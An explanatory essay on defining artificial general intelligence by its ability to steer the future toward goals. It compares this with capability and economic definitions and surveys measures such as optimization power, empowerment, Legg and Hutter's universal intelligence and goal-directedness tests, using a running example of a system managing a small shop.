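# Defining AGI by its control over the future

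## What does it mean to define AGI by its control over the future?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that could handle many kinds of problems, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. Several companies have named it as their goal, but researchers disagree about what would count as reaching it. Most definitions are capability definitions, which describe what a system must be able to do, such as match people on cognitive tasks or perform most jobs. A control definition instead defines AGI by its effect on the world, as an algorithm that, when run, moves the future toward goals across many kinds of situations. Control comes in degrees, and keeping a small shop open through a bad winter is a modest example.

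The control definition has no standard wording. It combines several statements that differ in important ways, and some are about "intelligence" or "steering" rather than AGI.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. The passage appears in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

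The word spread by another route, through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in the early 2000s wanted a title for a book and a name for a small community of like-minded researchers. According to IBM, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out in 2007. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, dates the coinage to 2002. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt their colleagues had settled for single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, took the new term as a put-down of everyone else's work.

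Goertzel's own definition required a fair degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. The control definition keeps much of this, but not the requirement of self-understanding, which Legg and others dropped.

### The definition in four parts

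In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. The shared features were that an individual interacts with surroundings it does not fully know in advance, and can succeed or fail by some objective. They condensed these features into one sentence, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their sentence leaves out reasoning, planning and memory. Legg and Hutter treated intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allowed that a machine might produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack.

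An outcome is a state of the world or a course of events, and a goal ranks outcomes as better or worse. An agent is a system that selects actions for their expected effects, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Marketing has stretched the word "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists among its recent uses almost any pipeline that connects a language model to tools or a data source. Here, the word is used in a sense closer to the classic definition recorded in *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), a system that senses and acts in a loop to achieve specified goals.

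Now suppose that the owner of a small shop asks a computer system for a business plan. The plan covers suppliers, prices and cash reserves, and experienced shopkeepers who read it call it excellent. A second owner hands a different system the shop itself, with the ordering account, the till and the authority to set prices. In March the main supplier goes bankrupt. In June roadworks halve the passing trade. In September the system discovers that, through its own mistake, it has been selling one line below cost. At the end of the year the shop is in profit. (Companies have tried this with real shops, but the imagined case is cleaner.)

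The system must have causal effects, meaning that running it makes a difference to what happens. The business plan makes a difference only if the owner acts on it, whereas the second system's orders and price changes reach suppliers and customers directly. Judging the difference means comparing the year with a counterfactual in which the system wasn't run. A shop on a busy corner with no rival might make money under almost any management, so its profit would be poor evidence of control.

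**Direction.** The system steers, which means it acts so that outcomes a goal ranks higher become more likely than they would otherwise have been. A burst pipe also changes the shop's year, but its effects don't favor any goal. The system looked for a new supplier in March and perhaps cut its orders in June, two different responses that served the same goal. An impressive system can lack direction altogether. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI systems that act, describes a model that generates a coherent simulated world but contains no goal-directed agent.

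**Breadth.** The control definition requires success across many situations, including ones that nobody foresaw. A chess engine steers very well toward checkmate but can do nothing about a bankrupt supplier. Legg and Hutter emphasize this because an agent that knows its surroundings completely has no need to learn or adapt. The definition also requires success with many goals. If the owner had wanted to close the shop without debts, or to find every employee another job, the same system should have been able to work toward that instead. Liron (2023) made this second kind of breadth into a separate definition in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*. A "goal-complete" AI takes any goal as input and outputs actions that steer the future toward it, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's program.

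"Any goal" cannot be taken quite literally. A commenter on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* pointed out that if it were, most goals would specify a position for every atom in the universe, and that averaged over all those goals, acting at random would do as well as anything else. This is easy to check for a system that ignores its goal. If there are N possible arrangements of atoms and one goal for each, the system's chances of producing the various arrangements add up to one, so its average success over all N goals is 1/N, however it behaves. A system that responds to its goal can in principle do better, but it gains almost nothing, because almost none of those arrangements could be reliably brought about by any action.

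The definition therefore needs a restricted or weighted class of goals. Legg and Hutter's formal score averages over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention another option in *From AGI to ASI*, which is to count only tasks of "current and future human interest". Both options require someone to choose which goals count and how much. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of AGI rests on assumptions about what is valuable or worth pursuing, and this is true of the control definition even though it refers to goals in general.

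The last part of the definition requires AGI to be an **algorithm**. Credit goes to the procedure that chose the actions, not to the shop's savings or reputation, so the procedure should still work in another shop. This rules out a product, which is a bundle of software, price and terms of use, and an event, such as a launch day or a year of fast economic growth.

We still need to say which procedure we mean. Today's leading systems are built around a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and use tools. The model on its own returns text, so to run a shop it needs a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an early example, a simulated town called Smallville, where each character consists of a language model and a written record of its observations.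 The program feeds important memories from each day into the model, which then writes a plan for the next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reviews work on coding agents, which found that changing the interface between model and computer can materially change performance even when the model stays the same.

So "the algorithm" might mean the trained model, the model with its harness, or the training procedure that produced the model. Genewein and colleagues favour the last when they compare current systems with the theoretical ideal, because that ideal is itself a learning algorithm. *Steering systems*, a forum post that comes close to stating the control definition, leans toward the second. It defines a steering system as one that, given a set of available actions and a specification of outcomes, chooses actions that lead to those outcomes better than a smart human could. It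 stresses that the term covers a system that has been "actually instantiated and run", not an algorithm in isolation. A single reply from a language model probably doesn't qualify in the real world, but several calls to the model can if they are joined by a little code and connected to outside software.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an algorithm controls nothing until it is run, and the control definition covers only what it does then. The model with its harness is the natural unit for questions about effects on the world, because nothing smaller can, for example, place an order with a supplier. A commenter in *Why do you define “AGI” through its internals* goes further, holding that there is one correct algorithm for general intelligence, which humans use, and that other systems only approximate it. The four parts above do not require that.

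### Four families of definition

The control definition has three main rivals. The first is a family of definitions that might be called the cognitive profile, which compare a system with the human mind, faculty by faculty or task by task. METR gives the common version, which is human-level ability or better on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind divided this into levels based on how a system compares with skilled people at non-physical tasks. They did not require autonomy and, as Scientific American noted, they left open which tasks to use. Genewein and colleagues also set AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but they base the idea on Legg and Hutter's score, so the border between this family and the control family is not sharp. François Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills, is also close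 to the border, because Bennett (2025) traces it back to Legg and Hutter.

Critics of the cognitive profile tend to say that a system can match it completely and still lack something. *a bad definition of agi*, a reply to a paper in which more than thirty authors proposed a definition of this kind, gives the example of a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. The post's author thinks language models lack whatever would prevent this, but admits that nobody has a precise name for it.

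A second family of definitions measures economic performance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of 2005, which tracks the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. They also cite a test from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, who would give a system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. This test has a good deal in common with the control definition, because a system gets no credit for a brilliant plan unless it makes the money. But it is narrower, because it sets only one goal.

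Other writers focus on AI's effect on society. The best-known term is "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has proposed a purely economic sign, growth of 10 per cent a year. These definitions depend on society adopting the technology, so a system that nobody deployed would not meet them, whatever it could do. The control definition depends instead on what the system would bring about if somebody ran it.

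OpenAI's 2018 charter falls between economic definitions of AGI and definitions based on control. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The economic half alone would admit a collection of tools that each did part of a job under close direction. "Highly autonomous" excludes such a collection and moves the definition toward control. OpenAI researchers, quoted in *Validity Is What You Need*, later described a system as more "agentic" the more adaptably it achieves complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. Adding "in most economically valuable work" to that description gives something close to the charter's definition. But the charter counts only goals that somebody would pay for, and it does not specify how much autonomy is enough. Some readers stress the economic half of the definition and others stress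 autonomy.

Definitions of AGI have moved away from control over time. *agi (disambiguation)* traces how they shifted from agency and adaptation to any new environment toward what is measurable and achievable, above all performance on human tests and human jobs. There is a good reason for this shift, since control takes longer to test. It takes at least a year to find out whether a system can keep a shop going, while one can grade a business plan in an afternoon.

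### Why the choice matters

An AI system might write better business plans than nine in ten shopkeepers and do as well on written tasks in law, medicine and engineering. Put in charge of a shop, the same system might manage for six weeks, then lose track of its stock and run out of cash. Even if they agree on these facts, someone who defines AGI by cognitive profile may say that it has arrived, while someone who defines it by control will say that it plainly has not. Someone who uses an economic definition would want to know how much paid work resembles writing the plan and how much resembles running the shop.

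The dispute is partly about a word, but people draw conclusions from it. An employer told that AGI exists may assume that the system can do a job without a supervisor, and a government may start planning for that. Under the control definition, this inference is sound for the kinds of job and goal that the definition covers. Under a test-based definition, it also requires that success on the test carry over to the job, which Mitchell doubts. She told Scientific American that a machine that passes an exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with the same score could do. Claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived met immediate objections, and it is hard to judge either side without knowing which definition it had in mind.

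Definitions of AGI also have legal and commercial consequences. Mitchell points out that some government policies refer to AGI, so what they cover depends on how the term is defined. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no regulation could fit all the definitions at once. In late 2024 the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft's contract tied AGI to systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, a declaration of AGI would at that time have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. A system could in principle pass the profit threshold by selling good business plans to enough shops.

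## How can the ability to steer outcomes be measured?

Control comes in degrees, so a definition of AGI based on control needs a way to measure how much a system has. Researchers have proposed several. One measures how unlikely a good result was, another measures how many different results a system could have produced, and a third averages a system's success over every situation that a computer could simulate. None could be applied to a real shop in its current form, mostly because each requires a choice that the mathematics leaves open.

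### Optimization power

In the essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how well they meet the goal in question, then finding the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The system's optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

Suppose a shop's year depends on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it replaces a bankrupt supplier in time and whether it notices a pricing mistake. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible years. The owner ranks them by profit, and the system achieves the fourth best. Four of the 1,024 years, or 1 in 256, are at least that good, and because 256 is 2^8, the system scores 8 bits. Each additional bit means that half as many years are at least as good as the one achieved. The best year would have scored 10 bits, a year in the middle of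 the ranking 1 bit, and the worst year 0.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes that you would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets you add scores from unrelated tasks. If the same system scores 8 bits in the first shop and 3 bits in a second, unrelated one, it scores 11 bits for the pair, because the shares multiply and so their logarithms add.

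Simple counting treats all 1,024 years as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several proposals, replaces the count with default probabilities, meaning the probabilities of each outcome if the system had not acted. The score is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well. For example, a shop on a busy corner with no rival might have had a 50% chance of one of its four best years under any management, in which case the system would score 1 bit instead of 8.

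Yudkowsky describes the score as a measure of surprise. Someone who believed that nothing was steering the shop would be very surprised by an 8-bit year, so such a year is evidence that something was. A commenter on the essay found a gap in this inference, which also misleads people who use p-values. Suppose we know that any system able to steer would manage at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against steering, although it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. We have to compare the probability of the result if a system was steering with its probability if none was.

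The calculation also takes the goal as given. Any sequence of thirty coin flips would score 30 bits relative to the goal of getting exactly that sequence. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses causal models to address the separate problem of working out which goal, if any, a system pursues.

### The count and the baseline

The score depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, which someone has to decide before calculating it. Suppose each of the 1,020 years that are worse than the one the system achieved is split into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the shop's awning. The good years are now 4 out of 10,204, and the score rises from 8 bits to 11.3, even though the system has done nothing new. An early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seemed to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else.

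Default probabilities remove this difficulty, because splitting an outcome into ten versions also splits its probability, so the total stays the same. But somebody has to choose the defaults. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives the example of space probes landing on a planet whose surface is hidden by fog. The probes roll a long way and end up close together, which is surprising until you learn that the planet has huge craters. He also imagines a rocket carrying samples from the planet back to Earth. One could spread the default probability evenly over all the space containing the two planets, over every outcome that releases the same amount of energy from the fuel, or only over the orbits the rocket could reach from its launch site. Each choice gives a different number of bits, and Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective way to pick one.

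His examples suggest that the more you know about a system, the less its results surprise you, so nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. One reader drew this conclusion in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Fixing the counterfactual avoids this problem. Suppose that, without a cleaning robot, a room would have stayed untidy with probability 2,047/2,048. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. Learning exactly how the robot works doesn't change the score, because the comparison is with the same room without the robot. Learning more about what would have happened in that room without the robot can raise or lower the score.

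The baseline can also be a person. Yudkowsky observes that people judging a machine tend to ignore any solution they find obvious, even one that a chimpanzee would struggle to find, and give credit only for what would have taken them some effort. By that standard, a system that scores 8 bits against random decisions might score zero against a competent shopkeeper, and both scores could be correct. An owner considering replacing her manager needs the score against the manager.

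### Two buttons

Another reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your own ranking and one that gets you a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The same reader pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a score can depend more on someone's location than on their abilities.

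A partial answer, already in Yudkowsky's essay, is to rank plans instead of outcomes. We calculate the share of available plans with an expected value at least as high as that of the plan the system chose. With two buttons there are only two plans, so pressing the better one scores 1 bit, however good the result. But we then need to know the probable consequences of each plan and put numbers on how good they are.

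Money can have the same effect as the buttons, though a less extreme one. If the shop system is given a million pounds to spend, its results will probably rank higher, even though its procedure for choosing actions hasn't changed. A commenter on the essay said that optimization power did not distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the raw number of bits in some arbitrary domain. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes into account both the resources a system uses and the range of problems it can handle.

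Efficiency has to be measured separately, because the number of bits doesn't depend on how the system reached the outcome. One commenter objected that the measure left out the number of trials. A system that rehearsed its year ten thousand times in simulation gets the same score as one that reached the same outcome on its first attempt.

### Attempts at repair

A ranking records that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. A system that achieves the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores about 0.58 bits, whether that outcome was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that distinguishes these cases by using utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to all of them, or multiplying them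 all by the same positive number, doesn't change the preferences, so it shouldn't change the score.

One repair in the post measures every utility from the worst outcome. The score then depends on what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This survives both kinds of change, but it gives the worst outcome too much influence. Let the three outcomes be worth 0, 9 and 10. The worst now contributes nothing to the total, so the other two supply all of it, and achieving the middle one scores 0 bits. It would also score 0 bits if it were worth 1 instead of 9, so the formula doesn't even separate the cases that motivated it. Now add a catastrophe worth minus a million that has no chance of happening. The score for the middle outcome jumps to about 0.58 bits. (The post has scores falling when one adds such a catastrophe. On its formula they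 rise, but either way an impossible event shouldn't matter.)

John Wentworth's approach, which the post also examines, converts utilities into probabilities, so that an outcome worth one unit more is twice as probable. It then uses a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions, one bit shorter for each extra unit of utility. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average description length. But the bits are just units of utility, so an owner who switches from counting pounds to counting pence multiplies every difference in score by 100.

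The post ends without settling on a measure. Its writers later proved a result that helps explain why: any measure that meets six seemingly reasonable requirements is just expected utility on some chosen scale. These include that rescaling the utilities makes no difference and that a higher expected utility always earns a higher score. Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement that a coin toss between two actions should score the average of the two. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would make the expected result at least as good as the action's.

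One commenter on the post argued that optimization is only movement up a ranking, and that numerical utilities become necessary when an agent has to choose between gambles. If five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best, the ranking can't settle whether a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D is better than a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. A ranking is adequate for craters and natural selection. But a system that runs a shop faces gambles like this every week, so a measure of how well it chooses should account for them.

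### Empowerment

All of these scores need a goal, but empowerment, a measure proposed by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, does not. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what its sensors will register some time later. Engineers use the same quantity, channel capacity, to describe how much a telephone line can transmit. Here the actions are the message, the world is the line, and the later sensor readings are what arrives at the other end.

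A system with four possible actions that lead to four distinct results has an empowerment of 2 bits, since it takes two yes-or-no answers to pick one result out of four. If the actions lead to only two distinct results, empowerment is 1 bit. It is 0 if every action leads to the same result, or if the result is random and doesn't depend on the action. Empowerment can also be calculated over several steps. Three steps with four actions each make 64 possible sequences, so empowerment could reach 6 bits. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps.

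Some researchers have used empowerment to control machines as well as to measure them. A controller that moves toward states of high empowerment can balance a pole on a moving cart without being given that task, presumably because a fallen pole leaves it with fewer ways to affect what happens next. Others have tried the idea in video games and on an underwater vehicle.

Empowerment measures potential control. It depends on the system's state and how the world responds to its actions, not on the system's policy. An expert and a random number generator in charge of the same till and ordering account therefore have the same empowerment. Empowerment also ignores the value of the results, so four possible awning colours count as much as four possible futures for the business. These are serious limits for measuring skill. Empowerment is more useful for checking that a comparison between systems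 is fair, because a system with more of it may do better only because it had more options.

### Universal intelligence

The measures discussed so far each describe one system in one setting, but the control definition also requires breadth across settings. Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition of intelligence into a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate.

They first had to decide how an agent learns its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would demand too much of the agent, since words don't work very well even with a dog or a cat. So they added a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation and measures how good the agent's situation is. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so changing the environment can also change the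 goal.

One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether the coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing 1 wins only 18 per cent of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to 2 wins 81 per cent. A test that used only fair coins would not distinguish the two players.

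The formula adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The following table compares two systems in an environment with K = 3 and another with K = 5.

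| | Reward where K = 3 (weight 1/8) | Reward where K = 5 (weight 1/32) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| System B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 |

System A wins because it is perfect in the simple environment, which counts four times as much as the other. With equal weights, System B would win by 1.5 to 1, because it does reasonably well in the simple environment and perfectly in the other. The effect of the weighting becomes extreme over the whole sum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet performance in environments of 100 bits or less determines the score almost completely. An environment with suppliers, customers and roadworks presumably needs well over 100 bits, so learning to run a shop would barely change a system's score.

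Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is advice for an agent that doesn't know which world it is in, and doesn't by itself show that someone evaluating the agent should give more weight to success in simple worlds.

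The formula offers one way to set the baseline. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a suitably symmetric set of weights gives a policy of purely random actions a score of exactly 1/2. To illustrate, suppose each environment is paired with a copy that reverses the rewards. A policy that ignores its rewards then loses in one whatever it gains in the other, so only a policy that responds to them can score above 1/2.

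### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

In 2000, several years before Legg and Hutter's formula appeared, Hutter described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on it. At each step, AIXI gives a weight of 2^(−L) to every L-bit program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It calculates how much reward each program would deliver after each possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted total. No other policy can score higher because these are essentially the weights in the formula.

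Nobody can build AIXI, because it isn't computable. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would need to know whether many shorter programs ever finish, and no general procedure can determine that. The intelligence score has the same problem. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe it as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can be sure it has reached it. They worked on an approximation that could serve as a practical test. In 2009, Veness, Hutter and three colleagues had described a simplified version of AIXI, which has had some success at a form of Pac-Man. The theory also places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and observations, so AIXI can't consider the possibility that something might damage or modify it, as could happen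 to the computer that runs a real shop.

A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or in theoretical terms on the choice of a reference machine. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

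The main example is a reference machine that makes AIXI "dogmatic". For any computable policy, such as always ordering the same stock, some reference machine makes one particular environment very easy to describe. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the machine leads AIXI to give this environment a weight of about 99 per cent, departing from the policy can be worth at most about 0.01 of the maximum reward, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. AIXI never learns that the penalty isn't real, because environments with and without it look the same until the agent departs from the policy.

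The choice of reference machine can therefore make Legg and Hutter's score almost anything. AIXI scores close to the minimum on some machines, and any computable policy can get close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to favour it. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective". In the score's defence, the machines in their proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that one of them is unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But there is no accepted test for which machines are natural. Two laboratories that agreed on a machine beforehand could still compare their systems, as long as neither claimed that everyone else must accept the scores as measures of intelligence.

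Bennett draws the more radical conclusion that it is pointless to make claims about software alone. Whether software succeeds depends on the hardware that turns it into behaviour and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result, so changing either can make successful software fail. This matters for the control definition, which credits an algorithm. It doesn't refute the definition, because one can still compare algorithms on the same hardware and in the same environment. But the result holds only for those conditions unless tests show that it carries over to others.

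### Goal-completeness and no free lunch

Even if every set of weights is open to dispute, giving all goals the same weight would let random actions do as well as anything else. Liron Shapira's idea of goal-completeness seems to invite equal weighting, and the commenter who raised this objection was applying the no-free-lunch theorem. If each option in a finite set gets a random value from a finite set, with every possible assignment equally likely, no method of searching for a good option does better on average than blind search.

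For example, suppose a shopkeeper has three plans, A, B and C, each of which either works or fails, and all eight combinations of results are equally likely. Plan A works in four of them. In the four where it fails, B works in two and C works in two. So whichever two plans she tries, in whatever order, at least one works in six of the eight combinations. She learns nothing about B or C from watching A fail, so intelligence can't help her choose which to try next.

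Now suppose that A and B are similar, so that they always work or fail together. Only four combinations remain. If A fails, B will fail too, so the shopkeeper should try C next. Trying A and then C succeeds in three of the four cases, while trying A and then B succeeds in only two. When plans are related, a searcher who knows how they are related can do better than one who doesn't.

Another commenter made essentially this reply to the objection. People's goals, and the worlds in which they pursue them, are not random draws from all logical possibilities. Shapira added a comparison with computers. "Most" possible computer programs would print enormous strings of near-random digits that no computer on Earth could realistically produce. Yet we still say that an ordinary computer can run any program, and we understand what that means.

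The reply refutes the claim that goal-completeness is meaningless, but it doesn't provide a measure, because it leaves open which goals count and how much. Legg and Hutter's weights are one way to settle this, but they depend on a reference machine, which shows how hard it is to weight goals without someone having to make a choice. The objector then asked whether a system that tries random actions forever is goal-complete, since it would eventually hit almost any target. Shapira conceded that a system that steers very slowly or very weakly becomes a degenerate case. His definition therefore depends on the word "effectively", and he thought the disagreement came down to whether optimization power is coherent enough to give that word a meaning. Legg and Hutter had met the same difficulty and concluded that intelligence must involve adapting quickly, because anyone can eventually find a solution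 by trying a vast number of them.

### What a usable measure would need

A practical test could avoid many of these problems by settling the open choices publicly and in advance. Before the system starts, the testers would write down the goal and how they will score results. Otherwise they could choose a ranking afterwards that made any result look like a success. They would also need a real baseline rather than an imagined one, such as similar shops run by ordinary managers or by a simple rule like reordering last month's stock. Every shop in the comparison should get the same money, accounts and permissions, so that differences in results reflect how the system chooses rather than what it was given. The testers would also have to record time, computing costs and the number of attempts, because otherwise a system that succeeded by chance would look as good as one that succeeded by planning.

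Measuring breadth requires a list of goals and situations, including some that the system's developers have not seen. Any average over that list depends on the weights chosen, so the testers should also publish the separate scores. Bennett compares systems without weights, counting one as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This method is hard to dispute, but it often cannot rank two systems. For example, systems A and B in the table above each do better in one environment, so neither counts as more adaptable.

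Large scores in bits would take many trials to establish. A claim of 8 bits means that the baseline does as well less than once in 256 tries. If 20 shops run without the system and none matches its profit, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a match is below about 14 per cent, which supports less than 3 bits. To support 8 bits, they would need about 770 baseline shops without a single match. Simpler measures take fewer trials. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. But these measures don't show how often the same results would have come about without the system.

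## When does an effect on the future count as pursuing a goal?

An asteroid that hits a town changes the town's future more than any shopkeeper could, but nobody thinks it was aiming. A thermostat changes very little, yet it seems to aim at something, because it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. Optimization power can't distinguish the two, because the asteroid scores many bits if the goal is taken to be a crater in exactly that spot.

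Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether something is pursuing a goal or only having an effect. These tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same four cases: a falling ball, a thermostat, a mouse looking for cheese and a firm setting its prices.

### Correcting errors

One influential account came out of war work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his collaborator Julian Bigelow, who had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). With Arturo Rosenblueth of Harvard Medical School, they then worked out a classification of behaviour that covered both animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) first separates active from passive behaviour by the source of its energy. A thrown object is passive because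 all its energy comes from the throw, and a falling ball is passive too. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target therefore behaves purposefully, while a clock does not, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position.

They made this more precise with negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour. Signals from the goal hold back any movement that would overshoot it. A thermostat works this way, and so does a mouse that follows the smell of cheese and turns when the smell gets weaker. A firm that cuts its price when unsold stock piles up is correcting an error too.

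But a firm can also work out the right price in advance and have no error to correct. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such cases purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their example was a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast to correct on the way. Behaviour planned beforehand therefore falls under only the vaguer half of their definition, which depends on how we interpret the behaviour. Such planning is a large part of what the control definition is meant to capture. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

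### Reaching the same place from many starts

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at the whole physical process instead of one device in it. In an optimizing system, some part of the world moves predictably toward "a small set of target configurations" from a broad range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. The asteroid isn't part of such a system, because a slight push years earlier would have made it miss the town, and nothing would have brought it back on course. A house with a thermostat is an optimizing system, because if you open a window, the temperature drops and then recovers. Similarly, a mouse goes around an obstacle, and a competent firm finds another supplier.

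A ball dropped over a flat floor lands below wherever you let go of it, so different starts lead to different spots. In a bowl, the same ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns there if you flick it. The ball and bowl therefore form an optimizing system under Flint's definition. This isn't absurd, because Flint is defining optimization rather than agency, but it makes his definition too broad to serve as a test for pursuing a goal.

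It is also unclear how small the target set has to be. If it could be nearly as large as the range of starting points, almost any process that settles down would qualify. One could set a limit using the share of outcomes from which optimization power is calculated. A control definition also has to attribute the effect to an algorithm, whereas Flint's definition applies to the system and its surroundings together. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that this leaves open which part is the agent. Flint suggests looking for a part through which one could redirect the whole system toward a different target, but *Discovering Agents* replies that changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up.

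### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps an observer predict what it will do, a view known as the intentional stance. Saying that a falling ball wants to be low adds nothing to what gravity already tells us. But hardly anyone could predict a mouse's next turn from the state of its cells, while anyone who knows that it is after the cheese can make a good guess. Knowing that a firm seeks profits helps in the same way. A thermostat falls in between, because ascribing a goal to it is useful to a tenant but unnecessary for the engineer who wired it.

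So the answer seems to depend on how much the observer knows, which was also a problem for optimization power. One way to remove this dependence is to use a fixed baseline for judging predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares predictions based on a goal with the guess that every option is equally likely.

The calculation begins with a utility function U, which assigns each outcome its utility. For every average level of utility that a system could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. This produces a range of imaginary goal-seekers, from hopeless to perfect, that have nothing in common except the goal. MEG is the score of whichever one best predicts the real system:

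MEG(π) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( log π′(d | o) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of the imaginary ones. The sum is over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes, o is what it has observed, and k is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary mouse that best predicts its behaviour also goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, the average log-probability of those predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log 0.5, or −0.69, for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.

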